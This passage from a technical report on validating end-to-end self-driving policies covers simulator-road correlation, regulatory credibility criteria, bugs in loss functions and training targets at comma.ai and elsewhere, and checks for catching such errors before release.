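F̄ is the average result on the road, Ḡ_n is the simulator's average for the same n scenes, and Ḡ_N is its average for the N further scenes. The factor β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10.0 m on the road and 9.5 m in the matching simulations, but 9.0 m in the further simulations. The road scenes were evidently a little easier than usual. With β = 0.8, the estimate falls to 10.0 + 0.8 × (9.0 − 9.5) = 9.6 m. If the simulator understated every distance by the same amount, the error would cancel, because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulator averages.

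A larger β removes more of the luck in the choice of road scenes but adds more of the random variation in the simulator runs. With the best value of β, the variance of the estimate is

Var = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² N/(N + n))

where σ² is the variance of the road results from scene to scene and r is the correlation between the road and simulator results. With 100 paired runs and 900 further simulator runs, N/(N + n) is 0.9:

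| Correlation r | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of road runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.271 | 369 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775 | 129 |

At a correlation of 0.9, 100 road runs combined with the simulator are equivalent to almost 400 road runs alone. At 0.5, the simulator adds the equivalent of only 29 road runs, or 33 with an unlimited number of simulations.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For junctions, they used 138 pairs of real and simulated events and 781 further simulations. The simulated and real values of the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Road testing alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. For bends, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulations, the variance for the same measure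 fell by 69.5%. In a separate experiment on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator was almost no help.

Some of the very high correlation at junctions probably comes from the scenes. A reconstruction starts with the other vehicles in their recorded positions, so at a crowded junction the distance to them is short both in the simulator and on the road, even if the simulator reproduces the policy's reactions poorly.

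The method is much less useful for crashes. If a policy crashes in one scene out of 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one crash in 138 road events is 1.4%. Without a crash, every road result is zero, so developers can't calculate a correlation. They could use close calls instead, but a simulator that reproduces ordinary distances well may be inaccurate in the last metre before an impact, where reconstructed images are often at their worst. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, dangerous failures.

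A correlation measured with one policy may not hold for the next version, which may brake later, go further from the recorded path or exploit a simulator artefact that did not affect the old one. Developers therefore need new paired runs after a substantial change to the policy. They also have to draw the additional simulated scenes from the same mix of driving as the road scenes. If they fill the simulator with difficult cases, the correction will shift the estimate towards those cases.

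### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

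The UN's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both divide credibility into five properties:

- Capability is what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it.
- Accuracy is how well it reproduces measured data.
- Correctness is how sound its data and algorithms are.
- Usability covers the training and experience that its operators need.
- Fitness for purpose is how well it suits the driving system and the conditions under assessment.

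A simulator that accurately reproduces dry motorways would not be fit for purpose if a manufacturer used it to show that a car brakes safely on ice. The manufacturer has to document the simulator, check its code, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that, under the UN guidelines, the manufacturer should also justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios used to validate it.

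The EU rules on credibility are still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking. In the annex that contains the credibility assessment, it changed only a diagram and a clause on how manufacturers manage safety among their contractors.

It is less clear how strictly authorities will apply the UN criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains the requirements with examples, including those on simulation, and a UN working party was still considering a revised draft in September 2026.

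Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also checks simulation models against physical tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, its procedure allows idealised perception, in which the driving software receives perfect information about its surroundings. A good result obtained this way does not show whether the cameras would detect a pedestrian. The option is also of little use for an end-to-end policy that takes only images and has no input for a list of objects.

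Evidence that simulator results predict the road can become outdated when the software changes. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that retraining the driving system or updating the simulator may invalidate some earlier comparisons between simulator and road but not others. They call for methods that identify which ones to repeat. Repeating all of them would be expensive for a company that releases a new network every few months.

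### Primary or supporting evidence

Waabi treats simulation as primary evidence, describing it as providing "the comprehensive evidence required for scientifically rigorous safety cases". Urtasun argues that life-threatening situations are too rare for a fleet to meet often enough on the road, and that staging them with people would be unethical and often impossible. In *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, Waabi also describes driving a real truck on a track while adding simulated vehicles and pedestrians to its sensor data. This tests the truck's real brakes, steering and computer without endangering anyone.

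A UN global technical regulation proposed alongside number 185 requires track and real-world testing as well as virtual testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was good at finding dangerous cases, but they concluded that it was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Luo and colleagues' method uses simulation to improve an estimate made from road data, so it still needs that data.

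The disagreement is largely about whether a simulator that is accurate in routine driving is also accurate in emergencies. Simulation is most valuable for situations that are too dangerous to drive, and paired tests mostly leave these out. Waabi's argument depends on accuracy carrying over to them, but its published scores don't measure whether it does. Track tests with dummies could provide some of the missing evidence, but they are slow and cover few situations.

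Simulation is much easier to justify for finding faults than for estimating crash rates. A simulated failure that engineers reproduce on a track is useful even if the simulator also raises false alarms. To estimate how often a policy will crash, developers also need to know how common each situation is on real roads and how often the simulator misses a failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither testing selected scenarios nor accumulating miles is always the better method.

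comma.ai uses simulation mainly as a filter, before volunteers try a new model on real roads.

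## Errors in the loss function and the training targets

Simulators and recorded drives can show that a policy drives badly, but the cause may be what developers trained it to do. comma.ai attributes most of openpilot's improvement to finding and fixing blatant bugs, and less to new machine-learning methods. Such bugs are hard to notice because the loss falls during training even when the objective is wrong.

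Four kinds of fault can produce a badly trained policy or spoil a well-trained one:

- A loss-function bug is a coding mistake that makes the computed loss differ from the one the developers intended.
- A misspecified loss is coded as intended but rewards driving that nobody wants.
- A wrong training target is a false answer in the data, such as a recorded path that lies to one side of where the car really went.
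- A mismatch between training and the car gives the network different images on the road, or runs it with less precise arithmetic.

Loss-function bugs, misspecified losses and wrong targets are all objective errors because they change what training optimizes. A mismatch, in which the network runs under conditions it never trained for, leaves the objective unchanged.

### Units, signs, masks and averages

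openpilot's policy outputs a curvature and an acceleration, so its loss has to combine errors in different units. Suppose developers intend to divide each error by its typical size before squaring it, but the code leaves out the division. An acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² then adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, and a curvature error of 0.002 per metre adds 0.002² = 0.000004. The acceleration error counts ten thousand times more.

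On the road, the curvature error is the dangerous one. At 30 m/s it moves the car sideways in one second by

½ · κ · v² · t² = ½ × 0.002 × 30² × 1² = 0.9 m

That moves a car 1.8 m wide from the middle of a 3.6 m lane to the lane line. The acceleration error moves the car only 0.1 m along the road in the same time. Developers would struggle to see the problem in the total loss, which rises by 0.03% if the curvature error doubles.

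Goff and colleagues' loss avoids this by having the network estimate the spread b of each output's error. For an error of average size e, the loss is lowest when b = e, where it equals 1 + log(2e). Reducing e by 10% therefore lowers the loss by about 0.105, whether the output is a curvature or an acceleration, and changing units only adds a constant. The method can't repair data with mixed units, such as steering angles that some cars record in degrees and others in radians.

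If the developers had never thought about scaling, the same unweighted formula would be a misspecified loss rather than a bug. The difference depends on what they intended, which outsiders can rarely establish from the code alone.

A reversed sign in front of the whole loss is easy to spot, because training then makes the policy steadily worse. A reversed sign on one term can be much less obvious. Suppose a human driver increases acceleration by 1 m/s², and the loss combines imitation with a penalty on abrupt changes:

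L = (a − 1)² + 0.5a²

Here a is the policy's own change in acceleration. The loss is lowest at a = 0.67, a gentler change than the human's, where it equals 0.33. If a programmer subtracts the penalty by mistake, the lowest loss is −1, at a = 2, which is twice as abrupt as the human's change. Anyone comparing the two losses would conclude that the faulty version had trained better.

A mask marks values that the loss should leave out. Suppose each recording lasts 60 seconds and the policy has to predict the car's position five seconds ahead. The last five seconds of a recording have no such position, so the program stores zeros there. If the code omits the mask, one in twelve training targets is zero. At 30 m/s the correct prediction is always 150 m, but the policy can't tell from the images which targets will be zero. Squared error is lowest at the average of the targets, 137.5 m, so the policy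 learns to plan about 8% too slowly. A validation program with the same omission would give this policy a lower mean squared error (1,719) than a policy that correctly predicts 150 m (1,875).

Averaging mistakes are just as easy to miss. If a car is ahead in 100 of 1,000 frames, the program should add up the distance errors in those 100 frames and divide by 100. If it divides by 1,000, an average error of 4 m appears in the training log as 0.4 m, and following distance gets a tenth of its intended weight in the loss.

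### OpenAI's reversed reward

A sign error occurred at OpenAI while researchers were using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that people would rate as positive. The objective was roughly r − βK, where r is the reward for the text, K measures how far the model has moved from natural language, and β is the weight of that penalty.

According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, because reversing the whole objective also rewards the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so the penalty again favoured natural language. With invented scores and β = 0.1, the effect looks like this:

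| Text | r | K | Intended, r − βK | Fully reversed, −r + βK | Actual bug, −r − βK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and positive | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Fluent and negative | −2 | 1 | −2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 50 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

A full reversal favours gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the actual bug favours fluent negative text, which the researchers called "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

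A driving reward with separate terms for comfort, lane-keeping and collisions could fail in the same way. If only the collision term had the wrong sign, the policy might hold its lane smoothly and accelerate towards stationary cars. Smooth driving is therefore weak evidence that every term has the right sign.

### Squared error and the obstacle

A loss can produce dangerous driving even if the code contains no mistake. Suppose an obstacle stands in the road, half of human drivers steer 10 degrees to the left of it (+10) and half steer 10 degrees to the right (−10). If the policy outputs the angle a, its average squared error is

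½(a − 10)² + ½(a + 10)² = a² + 100

The average squared error is lowest at a = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle, where it equals 100. It is 200 at either of the angles that people actually chose. For any set of recorded angles, the error is lowest at their mean, ȳ, because its slope, 2(a − ȳ), is zero only there. If 70% of drivers go left, the best-scoring angle is 4 degrees to the left, which nobody chose and which may still hit the obstacle.

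In *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash*, Henning traces the problem to an assumption implicit in minimising squared error, that the recorded steering angles follow a bell curve around one best value. At an obstacle or a fork, their distribution has two peaks, and the mean lies in the gap between them. More data or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to that mean. Henning found squared error in almost all the research he read on predicting steering angles, although he grants that navigation, lane detection and planning can reduce the danger in a complete system.

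Absolute error, the basis of openpilot's loss, doesn't solve the problem by itself. If half the drivers steer at −10 and half at +10, the average absolute error is 10 for every angle from −10 to +10, so driving into the obstacle scores the same as avoiding it. If the split is uneven, the majority's choice has the lowest error.

### Training several hypotheses

The usual remedy is to let the network propose several paths, called hypotheses or modes, each with a probability. How the loss combines them is critical. One obvious formula, the mixture-of-experts loss, weights each hypothesis's error by its probability:

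L = Σ pₘLₘ

For the obstacle, using squared errors, this averages Σ pₘ(aₘ² + 100). It is lowest when every hypothesis is zero, so the network ends up with several copies of the same collision. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which Goff and colleagues cite for their own loss, found this "mode collapse" in experiments and proposed a replacement:

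L = −log pₘ* + α · Lₘ*

Here m* is the hypothesis closest to the path the human drove, and α is a weight. As *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) explains, one part of this loss trains the probabilities, and the other penalises only the closest hypothesis.

Suppose two steering hypotheses start at +3 and −3 degrees. Training moves only the hypothesis closer to the human's steering angle, so the first moves towards +10 when the human steers to +10, and the second towards −10 when the human steers to −10. They end at +10 and −10 with no steering error, each with a probability of one half. The remaining loss is −log ½ = 0.69, which reflects real uncertainty about which way a driver will go.

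The method can still fail if the hypotheses start in the wrong places. If one starts at −30 and the other at 0, the second is closer to both human choices, so it receives all the training and stays at 0, while the first never changes.

Which hypothesis is selected also depends on how "closest" is defined. In an example from the 2018 paper, the recorded path is closest to a right-turn hypothesis by displacement but to a straight-ahead hypothesis by angle. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving on Unstructured Roads* (2024) therefore uses both distance and angle to select the hypothesis.

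The car also has to follow a single path. If two hypotheses have nearly equal probabilities, the more probable one may change from frame to frame, and a policy that alternates between left and right drives roughly straight.

Averaging can be useful when the choice is between speeds. If a driver might either stop or continue at 10 m/s, a policy that outputs a speed in between at least slows down. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) found that policies in CARLA relied on this effect, though their developers had not planned it. When the network was uncertain, its averaged path points lay closer together and the car slowed. The paper proposes making the averaging explicit, which reduced collisions. The network gives a probability to each of several target speeds, and the car drives at the weighted average. With a 40% probability of stopping and 60% of continuing at 10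 m/s, it drives at 6 m/s.

Jaeger also found that policies recovered from sideways errors by steering towards the next point on their navigation route. An imitation loss rewards any cue that helps to predict the recorded path, even if it is a poor reason to steer. KE:SAI names this target-point bias and the habit of copying the car's recent motion as the two main problems its training method had to overcome.

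### Rewards that favour crashing or standing still

In reinforcement learning, developers have to set a penalty for each kind of mistake. These penalties matter more now that policies trained on rewards lead planning benchmarks. In Wang's DriveZero, the camera-based policy learns from a teacher and has no human trajectories to learn from, so an error in the teacher's reward would give it wrong training targets.

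*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) examined the rewards used in published research and found flaws in nearly all of them. Such flaws are easy to introduce. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 points for a crash, which ends the drive. On a ten-minute trip, driving 2 m/s faster earns 1,200 extra points, so a policy that drives faster and crashes at the end of every trip still scores 200 points more than a careful one.

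A larger penalty would correct this for a skilled policy but make another problem worse. The current penalty is already too large early in training, when a policy might cover 300 m per attempt and crash in half of them. Its average score is then 300 − 500 = −200, so it can do better by never moving.

Developers often add intermediate rewards to help a beginner, a practice called reward shaping, and these can introduce faults of their own. Suppose the car earns a point for every metre it gets closer to its destination but loses nothing for moving away. On a roundabout 40 m across, with a distant destination, it earns about 40 points per lap and can keep circling indefinitely. Potential-based shaping prevents this by rewarding the change in a quantity Φ, such as the negative of the distance to the destination:

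Σ (Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = Φ_end − Φ_start

After a full lap the car is back where it began, so the sum is zero.

The Tartu policies that swerved round a stop line similarly exploited a gap in their reward, and DiffusionDriveV2 drove worse in closed loop after its developers used an open-loop score as its reward. In both cases the training program computed the reward its designers had specified, so these are misspecified rewards, not coding bugs.

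A sensible reward doesn't guarantee a good policy either. On Practical AI, Schäfer described a very simple reward for low-level steering control, given for following the policy's commands without oscillating the wheel. He said optimising even this is "not trivial" in a noisy real environment, partly because cars respond late and unpredictably to commands. comma.ai uses conventional methods for steering control, including live estimates of each car's tyre stiffness and friction.

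### Three wrong targets at comma.ai

Imitation learning needs a record of where the human drove, but no sensor measures the car's path directly. comma.ai calculates it with a localiser, a program that combines readings from several sensors to estimate the car's motion. Three of the company's best-described bugs came from errors in the calculated paths.

In 2017 openpilot tended to drive slightly to the right. Engineers knew about this for months but had no satisfactory explanation. The main cause was the gyroscope, which measures rotation. Gyroscopes usually have a bias, so they report a small rotation even when still. The device's Android software corrected the bias whenever it detected that the device was at rest, so the reading was accurate when the car set off. The bias then changed as the device warmed up, and the software didn't correct it again because the device was no longer at rest.

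If a gyroscope bias adds a false rotation of 0.05 degrees per second to the right, the calculated path of a car at 30 m/s is about 33 cm too far right after five seconds. The bias changed with temperature in a similar way on every device, so the errors were in the same direction and more data from the same devices would not have helped. If every device had its own random bias, the average over 100 devices would be only about a tenth as large as a typical single bias. comma.ai solved the problem with a localiser that estimated the bias accurately while the car was moving.

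In 2019 openpilot users reported that their cars were leaving their lanes on clearly marked roads. The system still relied on lane lines, and in bright daylight its model sometimes detected one running down the middle of the lane. Engineers found the same line in the training data. Sunlight reflecting off the car's bonnet made a white patch in the image, and the detector that produced the training targets classified it as a marking just in front of the car. Because the patch stayed in front of the moving car, the software that reconstructed the road turned it into a continuous line.

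A false line like this can move the car a long way. In a lane 3.6 m wide, the true left line is 1.8 m from the middle. If the software takes a false line in the middle of the lane as the right-hand edge, it places the lane's centre 0.9 m too far left. comma.ai added correctly labelled examples of such reflections, retrained the detector, and then trained a new driving model on the corrected training targets.

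In October 2020 several users complained that openpilot crossed the inner lane line in bends, apparently always long, sweeping ones at night. The localiser partly relied on visual odometry, which estimates the car's motion from the way fixed points shift between camera images. On a dark road with a long continuous line, it treated the edges of the patch lit by the headlamps as fixed points, although they moved with the car. Software can normally discard a few misleading points because they disagree with the rest, but here there was little else to track. The calculated motion was biased towards the inside of the bend, and the policy learned to drive there. comma.ai improved the matching and rejection of points, and a retrained model resolved the complaints.

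Labels drawn by people can also be wrong. According to Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*, the computer-vision firm Roboflow hand-checked the 15,000 images in a widely used public driving dataset and found problems in 4,986 (33%). Thousands of vehicles and hundreds of pedestrians had no label.

Missing labels distort testing as well as training. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians but only 90 are labeled. If a detector finds all 100, ten of its detections are counted as false alarms and it scores 90%. A detector that has learned to miss the ten unlabeled pedestrians scores 100%, so developers who rely on this figure would choose it over the one that finds everyone.

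### Different conditions in the car

openpilot has supported several cameras and mounting positions, and some of them supply a smaller image than the network expects. The software then pads the image with a border. In one version, the training code filled the border by repeating the pixels at the edge, while the code in the car filled it with zeros, which appear green in the camera's colour format. The network had learned to drive with one kind of border and received the other on the road.

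comma.ai wrote four variants of this bug over the years. Its training software and the software in the car are completely separate, both changed often, and the company rarely tested whether they matched. Each time, the model drove worse in the car than the tests during training had indicated.

The driver-monitoring model, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, had a similar problem. comma.ai compared how often the model gave distraction alerts in users' cars with how often it did in offline tests. The rates differed by 60%, which probably explained complaints that the tests had not predicted.

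The offline tests ran on an ordinary computer processor. In the car, the model ran on a signal-processing chip that stores numbers in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. Developers can prepare a network for this rounding by simulating it during training, but a bug in comma.ai's training code, outside the loss function, had left some layers unprepared.

The chip also used one scale for all the values in a group. If a group contains one output that ranges from −50 to 50 and another that is a probability, the 256 available levels are about 0.4 apart, so the probability can only be roughly 0, 0.4 or 0.8. comma.ai adjusted the model so that its outputs had similar ranges. This change and the corrected training code made the results on the chip much more accurate.

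A change of hardware can also make correct software faulty. The phones in comma.ai's 2019 devices had camera lenses mounted on springs, so the lenses shifted when the car braked or accelerated. The company wrote software to push the lens back into focus. When it switched to another make of phone, it kept the software without checking whether the new lenses needed it. They didn't, and the correction blurred the image whenever the car accelerated or braked hard. This degraded the policy's input but did not affect the training targets or the loss.

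### When every check shares the fault

Errors in the loss function or training targets are most dangerous when they also affect the tests. Suppose a gyroscope bias shifts every recorded path 15 cm to the right, and human drivers vary around their usual path by about 20 cm. A policy trained on these recordings learns to drive 15 cm too far right. Its mean squared error on held-out recordings is 0.20² = 0.04 m², because those recordings contain the same shift. A policy that drives in the right place has an error of 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.0625 m², so its validation loss is 56% higher.

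A simulator built from the same recordings can give this result too. In on-policy training, the supervisor plans a way back to where the human ended up, so if the localiser places the human 15 cm too far right, the supervisor guides the policy there. If the simulator then measures how far the car settles from the recorded path, the measured error is zero. The training loss, validation loss and simulator results are all good, but they depend on the same faulty measurement, although a developer might count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

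comma.ai had fewer checks than this in 2017. Its only training metric was a validation loss with no units, and it had no closed-loop simulation tests. A loss without units can't be translated into centimetres of lane position, so even a developer who suspected a drift to the right could not have looked for it there.

The company's newer system still has a common source of error, because Goff and colleagues take the car's recorded position and orientation from a single filter that combines satellite positioning with camera images. A systematic error in that filter could affect the motion the world model learns to follow, the path the policy learns to drive, and the score on the 1,500 held-out recordings. MetaDrive is less exposed because it calculates the car's lane position from its own road geometry.

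Outputs from the same network can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On the night-time bends in 2020, the predicted path and the predicted lane lines were both biased towards the inside. A check that the path ran between the predicted lines could have passed even as the car crossed the real line.

Other faults can go undetected in a similar way. If training and validation call the same loss code, a missing mask affects both. If every test before release pads images the way the training code does, none of them can show that the car pads them differently.

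### How many were loss-function bugs?

Most documented failures in driving systems had causes other than a bug in the loss function. Of eight that comma.ai has described publicly, three were wrong targets (the drift to the right, the bonnet reflections and the night-time bends), two were mismatches between training and the car (the padding, counted once, and the driver-monitoring model), two were flaws in training simulators (the warped images and the missing pitch), and one was the faulty focus correction. The unlabelled pedestrians were also wrong targets, and the Tartu stop-line case was a misspecified reward. OpenAI's reversed sign was a coding bug in an objective, but it affected a language model.

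The five crashes that NHTSA is investigating, which Lambert reported in September 2026, don't belong in this count. A crash into a stopped vehicle could result from a training fault, the radar, the cruise control or an inattentive driver.

The count of zero doesn't establish that loss-function bugs are rare in driving. Developers probably fix the obvious ones within hours and never write about them, while subtle ones may make a policy only slightly worse. A wrong target is easier to identify afterward, because engineers can look at the recording and see that the target marks a lane line where there is none.

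Outsiders also have little chance of finding a bug in code they can't read. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) tried to reproduce openpilot without its training details or data, so it built and trained its own version, OP-Deepdive. A mistake in comma.ai's loss would not have appeared in that version. On Practical AI, Schäfer discussed simulator artefacts and how hard it is to optimise rewards, but described no coding mistakes in a loss. He said that comma.ai was not against publishing its training code. KE:SAI has released the code and data for its own policy, along with a log of more than 50 experiments, including those that failed.

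## Finding objective errors before release

Developers who can read the training code have several ways to find an objective error before a policy reaches a car. They usually start with checks that take seconds and leave those that need a trained network until last:

| Check | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-computed cases | Wrong signs, units, masks and averages | A loss that is coded as intended but rewards bad driving |
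| Gradient check | Wrong hand-written derivatives | A wrong formula with correct derivatives |
| Fitting a tiny dataset | Training that hardly works at all | Faults that still let the loss fall |
| Second implementation | Mistakes in only one of the two versions | Mistakes in the shared specification |
| Comparison with an independent sensor | Bias in the recorded paths | Errors that affect both sensors |
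| Inspection by lighting, speed and turn direction | Faults limited to certain conditions | Conditions that nobody separated |
| Monitoring the training run | Broken updates and mismatched weights | A wrong formula applied consistently |
| Behaviour tests | Bad driving, whatever its cause | Situations outside the tests |
| Mirror-image test | A constant pull to one side | Faults that are the same on both sides |
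| Comparison with the car's own chip | Padding, rounding and conversion faults | Faults present on both machines |

### A sign error that barely changes the loss

Suppose a team trains a policy to predict how far the car will move forwards and sideways in the next two seconds. The loss includes a small term that favours returning to the middle of the lane:

L = (forward error)² + (m − h)² + 0.25(m + y)²

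Here y is the car's current distance to the left of the middle, m is the leftward movement that the policy predicts, and h is the human driver's, all in metres. The car would end up at m + y, so the last term is zero if the car reaches the middle. A programmer writes m − y by mistake.

If a car is 10 cm left of the middle and its human driver drives straight, then y = 0.1 and h = 0. The correct loss is lowest at m = −0.02, a 2 cm move towards the middle, while the faulty loss is lowest at m = +0.02, a 2 cm move away from it. At either minimum, the two sideways terms add up to 0.002. If the forward error is 1 m, the total loss is therefore 1.002 with or without the mistake. If the human had moved 1 cm back towards the middle, the two totals would differ by less than 0.1%.

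### Checking the loss code

For a hand-computed case, a developer works out the loss on paper for a few simple inputs and checks that the code gives the same answer. A car 10 cm to the left that moves 10 cm to the right ends up in the middle, so the last term should be zero. The faulty code returns 0.25 × (−0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.01. This is the first check that exposes the mistake, but only with a suitable case. If the car starts in the middle (y = 0) or goes straight (m = 0), m + y and m − y have the same square and the faulty code passes. A developer may well choose such a case because zeros make the arithmetic easy.

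In a sign test, the developer moves the prediction 1 cm towards the middle and checks that the term falls, without needing to know its exact value. Starting from m = 0, the correct term falls from 0.0025 to 0.0020, while the faulty one rises to 0.0030. In a test of measurement units, an error of one degree and an error of 0.01745 radians should give the same loss.

To test a mask, the developer first replaces the excluded values with absurd numbers, which should leave the loss unchanged. The developer then alters an included value, which should change the loss. This second step is needed because a mask can also exclude too much. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. The system found a mask that left out the marker at the end of each reply, so the model was not trained to stop.

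Developers can also check an untrained network's loss against a known value. If the network gives five candidate paths roughly equal probabilities, the −log p part of the loss should start near ln 5 = 1.61. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) includes a check of this kind in a set of 18 that run on a single batch of data, typically in about a second.

A gradient check compares the slope that the training program uses with one measured by changing the input slightly:

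slope ≈ [L(m + δ) − L(m − δ)] / 2δ

For the faulty loss at m = 0, both methods give −0.05, so the code passes. The program differentiates the formula correctly, but the formula itself is wrong. Modern frameworks calculate derivatives automatically, so this check is mainly useful where programmers have written the derivative code themselves.

Developers also commonly train the network on one small batch of examples, which it should be able to memorise. This is a weak test if they only require the loss to fall. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, which cause no crash or error message, into published network designs. On 191 designs not used to develop Gwardys's checking tool, fitting one batch exposed 22% of the bugs, while the tool's full set of checks exposed 78%. In an earlier group of 103 designs, fitting one batch detected 89% of learning rates set to zero but none of the unused layers.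 It also missed a hand-written derivative with a missing factor.

The 78% figure doesn't apply to the lateral example, because none of the 17 kinds of bug was a wrong sign or weight in the loss formula. The faulty lateral loss would also pass the one-batch test, because it falls as far as the correct loss.

### Comparing two implementations

A second programmer can reimplement the loss from the specification in simple, unoptimized code and run both versions on the same examples. This would expose the sign error unless the second programmer copied the formula from the first. The results will rarely match exactly, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the team has to decide how large a difference to accept.

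*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets this tolerance by running the trusted version twice, the second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how far harmless rounding can spread. It then compares the trusted version with the code under test over one training step. *TTrace* detected 11 known and three new silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a framework for training language models on many processors. One silent bug took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to shift the loss by 3%.

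Wen and colleagues compare each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three frameworks and five language models. Comparisons of individual parts were the first checks to reveal 29 of the silent problems, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed whole-run checks. In one case, a loading error swapped the rows and columns of some square weight matrices. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but fell steadily, so the run passed.

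Noise and a defect can produce differences of similar size. One of Plumbline's checks fails when a difference exceeds four times the measured noise. Differences reached 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and the smallest difference in a step that failed because of a known defect was 4.35 times the noise.

Old code can also serve as the second version. When comma.ai rewrote the training software for its driver-monitoring model in 2025, it checked that the new model was equivalent to the one already in users' cars. Such a comparison protects against new mistakes but preserves any in the old code.

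### Checking the targets

Engineers can check the training targets by fitting a few cars with a separate instrument, such as a downward-facing camera that measures the distance to the painted line. They then replay the recorded drives through the localiser and compare its path with the instrument's measurements.

The average difference indicates bias, but measuring it takes several drives. Suppose the localiser places the car 15 cm too far right on average, and the error on individual drives varies by about 20 cm around that average. The uncertainty in the average of n drives is then about 20/√n cm. That is about 20 cm after one drive, which is more than the bias, but about 5 cm after 16.

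An instrument used to check another must not share its faults. A second program reading the same gyroscope would share the gyroscope's errors. Reflections from tall buildings may cause errors in a more expensive satellite receiver as well as an ordinary one, but they would not affect a downward-facing camera.

Engineers also need to separate the errors by lighting, speed and turn direction. Suppose the targets lie 30 cm too far towards the inside of every bend at night. The error is 30 cm to the left in left-hand bends and 30 cm to the right in right-hand ones, so the average is zero if there are equal numbers of each. Averaging the night drives separately would still give zero, but separating them by turn direction as well would reveal the fault.

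Three kinds of lighting, four speed ranges and three directions make 36 groups. If a group is flagged as suspicious when its error would arise by chance one time in 20, about two groups will be flagged even if nothing is wrong. Engineers can retest the flagged groups on new recordings and look at the images before changing anything.

### Monitoring the training run

Some faults appear only after training starts. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 silent training errors with known causes. About a third came from users' code and another third from the training framework. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers.

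TrainCheck derives rules from well-tested example programs and checks new runs against them. One rule is that copies of the same weights on different processors must stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real-world silent errors within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors that watched signals such as loss and accuracy detected two in total. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs.

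It would probably miss the lateral sign error. The weights would update normally and stay equal across processors, and other people's programs contain no rule about how a team's own centring term should behave.

### Testing the trained policy

The trained policy needs a pass criterion that is independent of the training loss and the training targets. Evaluating the policy with the faulty loss gives 1.002, the figure the team would expect from correct code, but the fault is obvious when the team measures the car's distance from the middle of a simulated lane. Suppose the car starts 10 cm from the middle and completes each two-second movement before the policy plans the next. After ten seconds, the offset shrinks to about 3 cm with the correct loss, falling by a fifth with each movement, but grows to 25 cm with the faulty loss, rising by a fifth each time. A test that requires the car to finish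 within 20 cm of the middle would fail a policy trained with the faulty loss.

Behaviour tests can also expose misspecified losses and wrong targets, which a comparison of the loss code with its specification cannot find. But they give little indication of the cause, and the team must complete a full training run before using them. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause easier to find. Before comma.ai moved to its learned simulator, which produces five frames per second instead of 20, it trained a policy at the lower rate in the old simulator to confirm that the rest of the training system still worked, according to *openpilot 0.9.9*.

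A mirror-image test looks for a constant pull to one side. Developers flip a camera image left to right, run the policy on both versions and calculate

bias = ½ [κ(image) + κ(mirrored image)]

where κ is the requested curvature, positive to the left. An unbiased policy gives opposite answers, which add up to zero. If it gives 0.0012 per metre for the original and −0.0008 for the mirrored image, the bias is 0.0002 per metre to the left. At 30 m/s this moves the car 9 cm sideways in one second.

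The test suits simple scenes such as a straight one-way road. On a two-way road, flipping the image puts the car on the wrong side, so a correct policy may respond differently. The test would miss the lateral sign error because that error pushes the car away from the middle equally on both sides. It would also miss targets that lie towards the inside of every bend.

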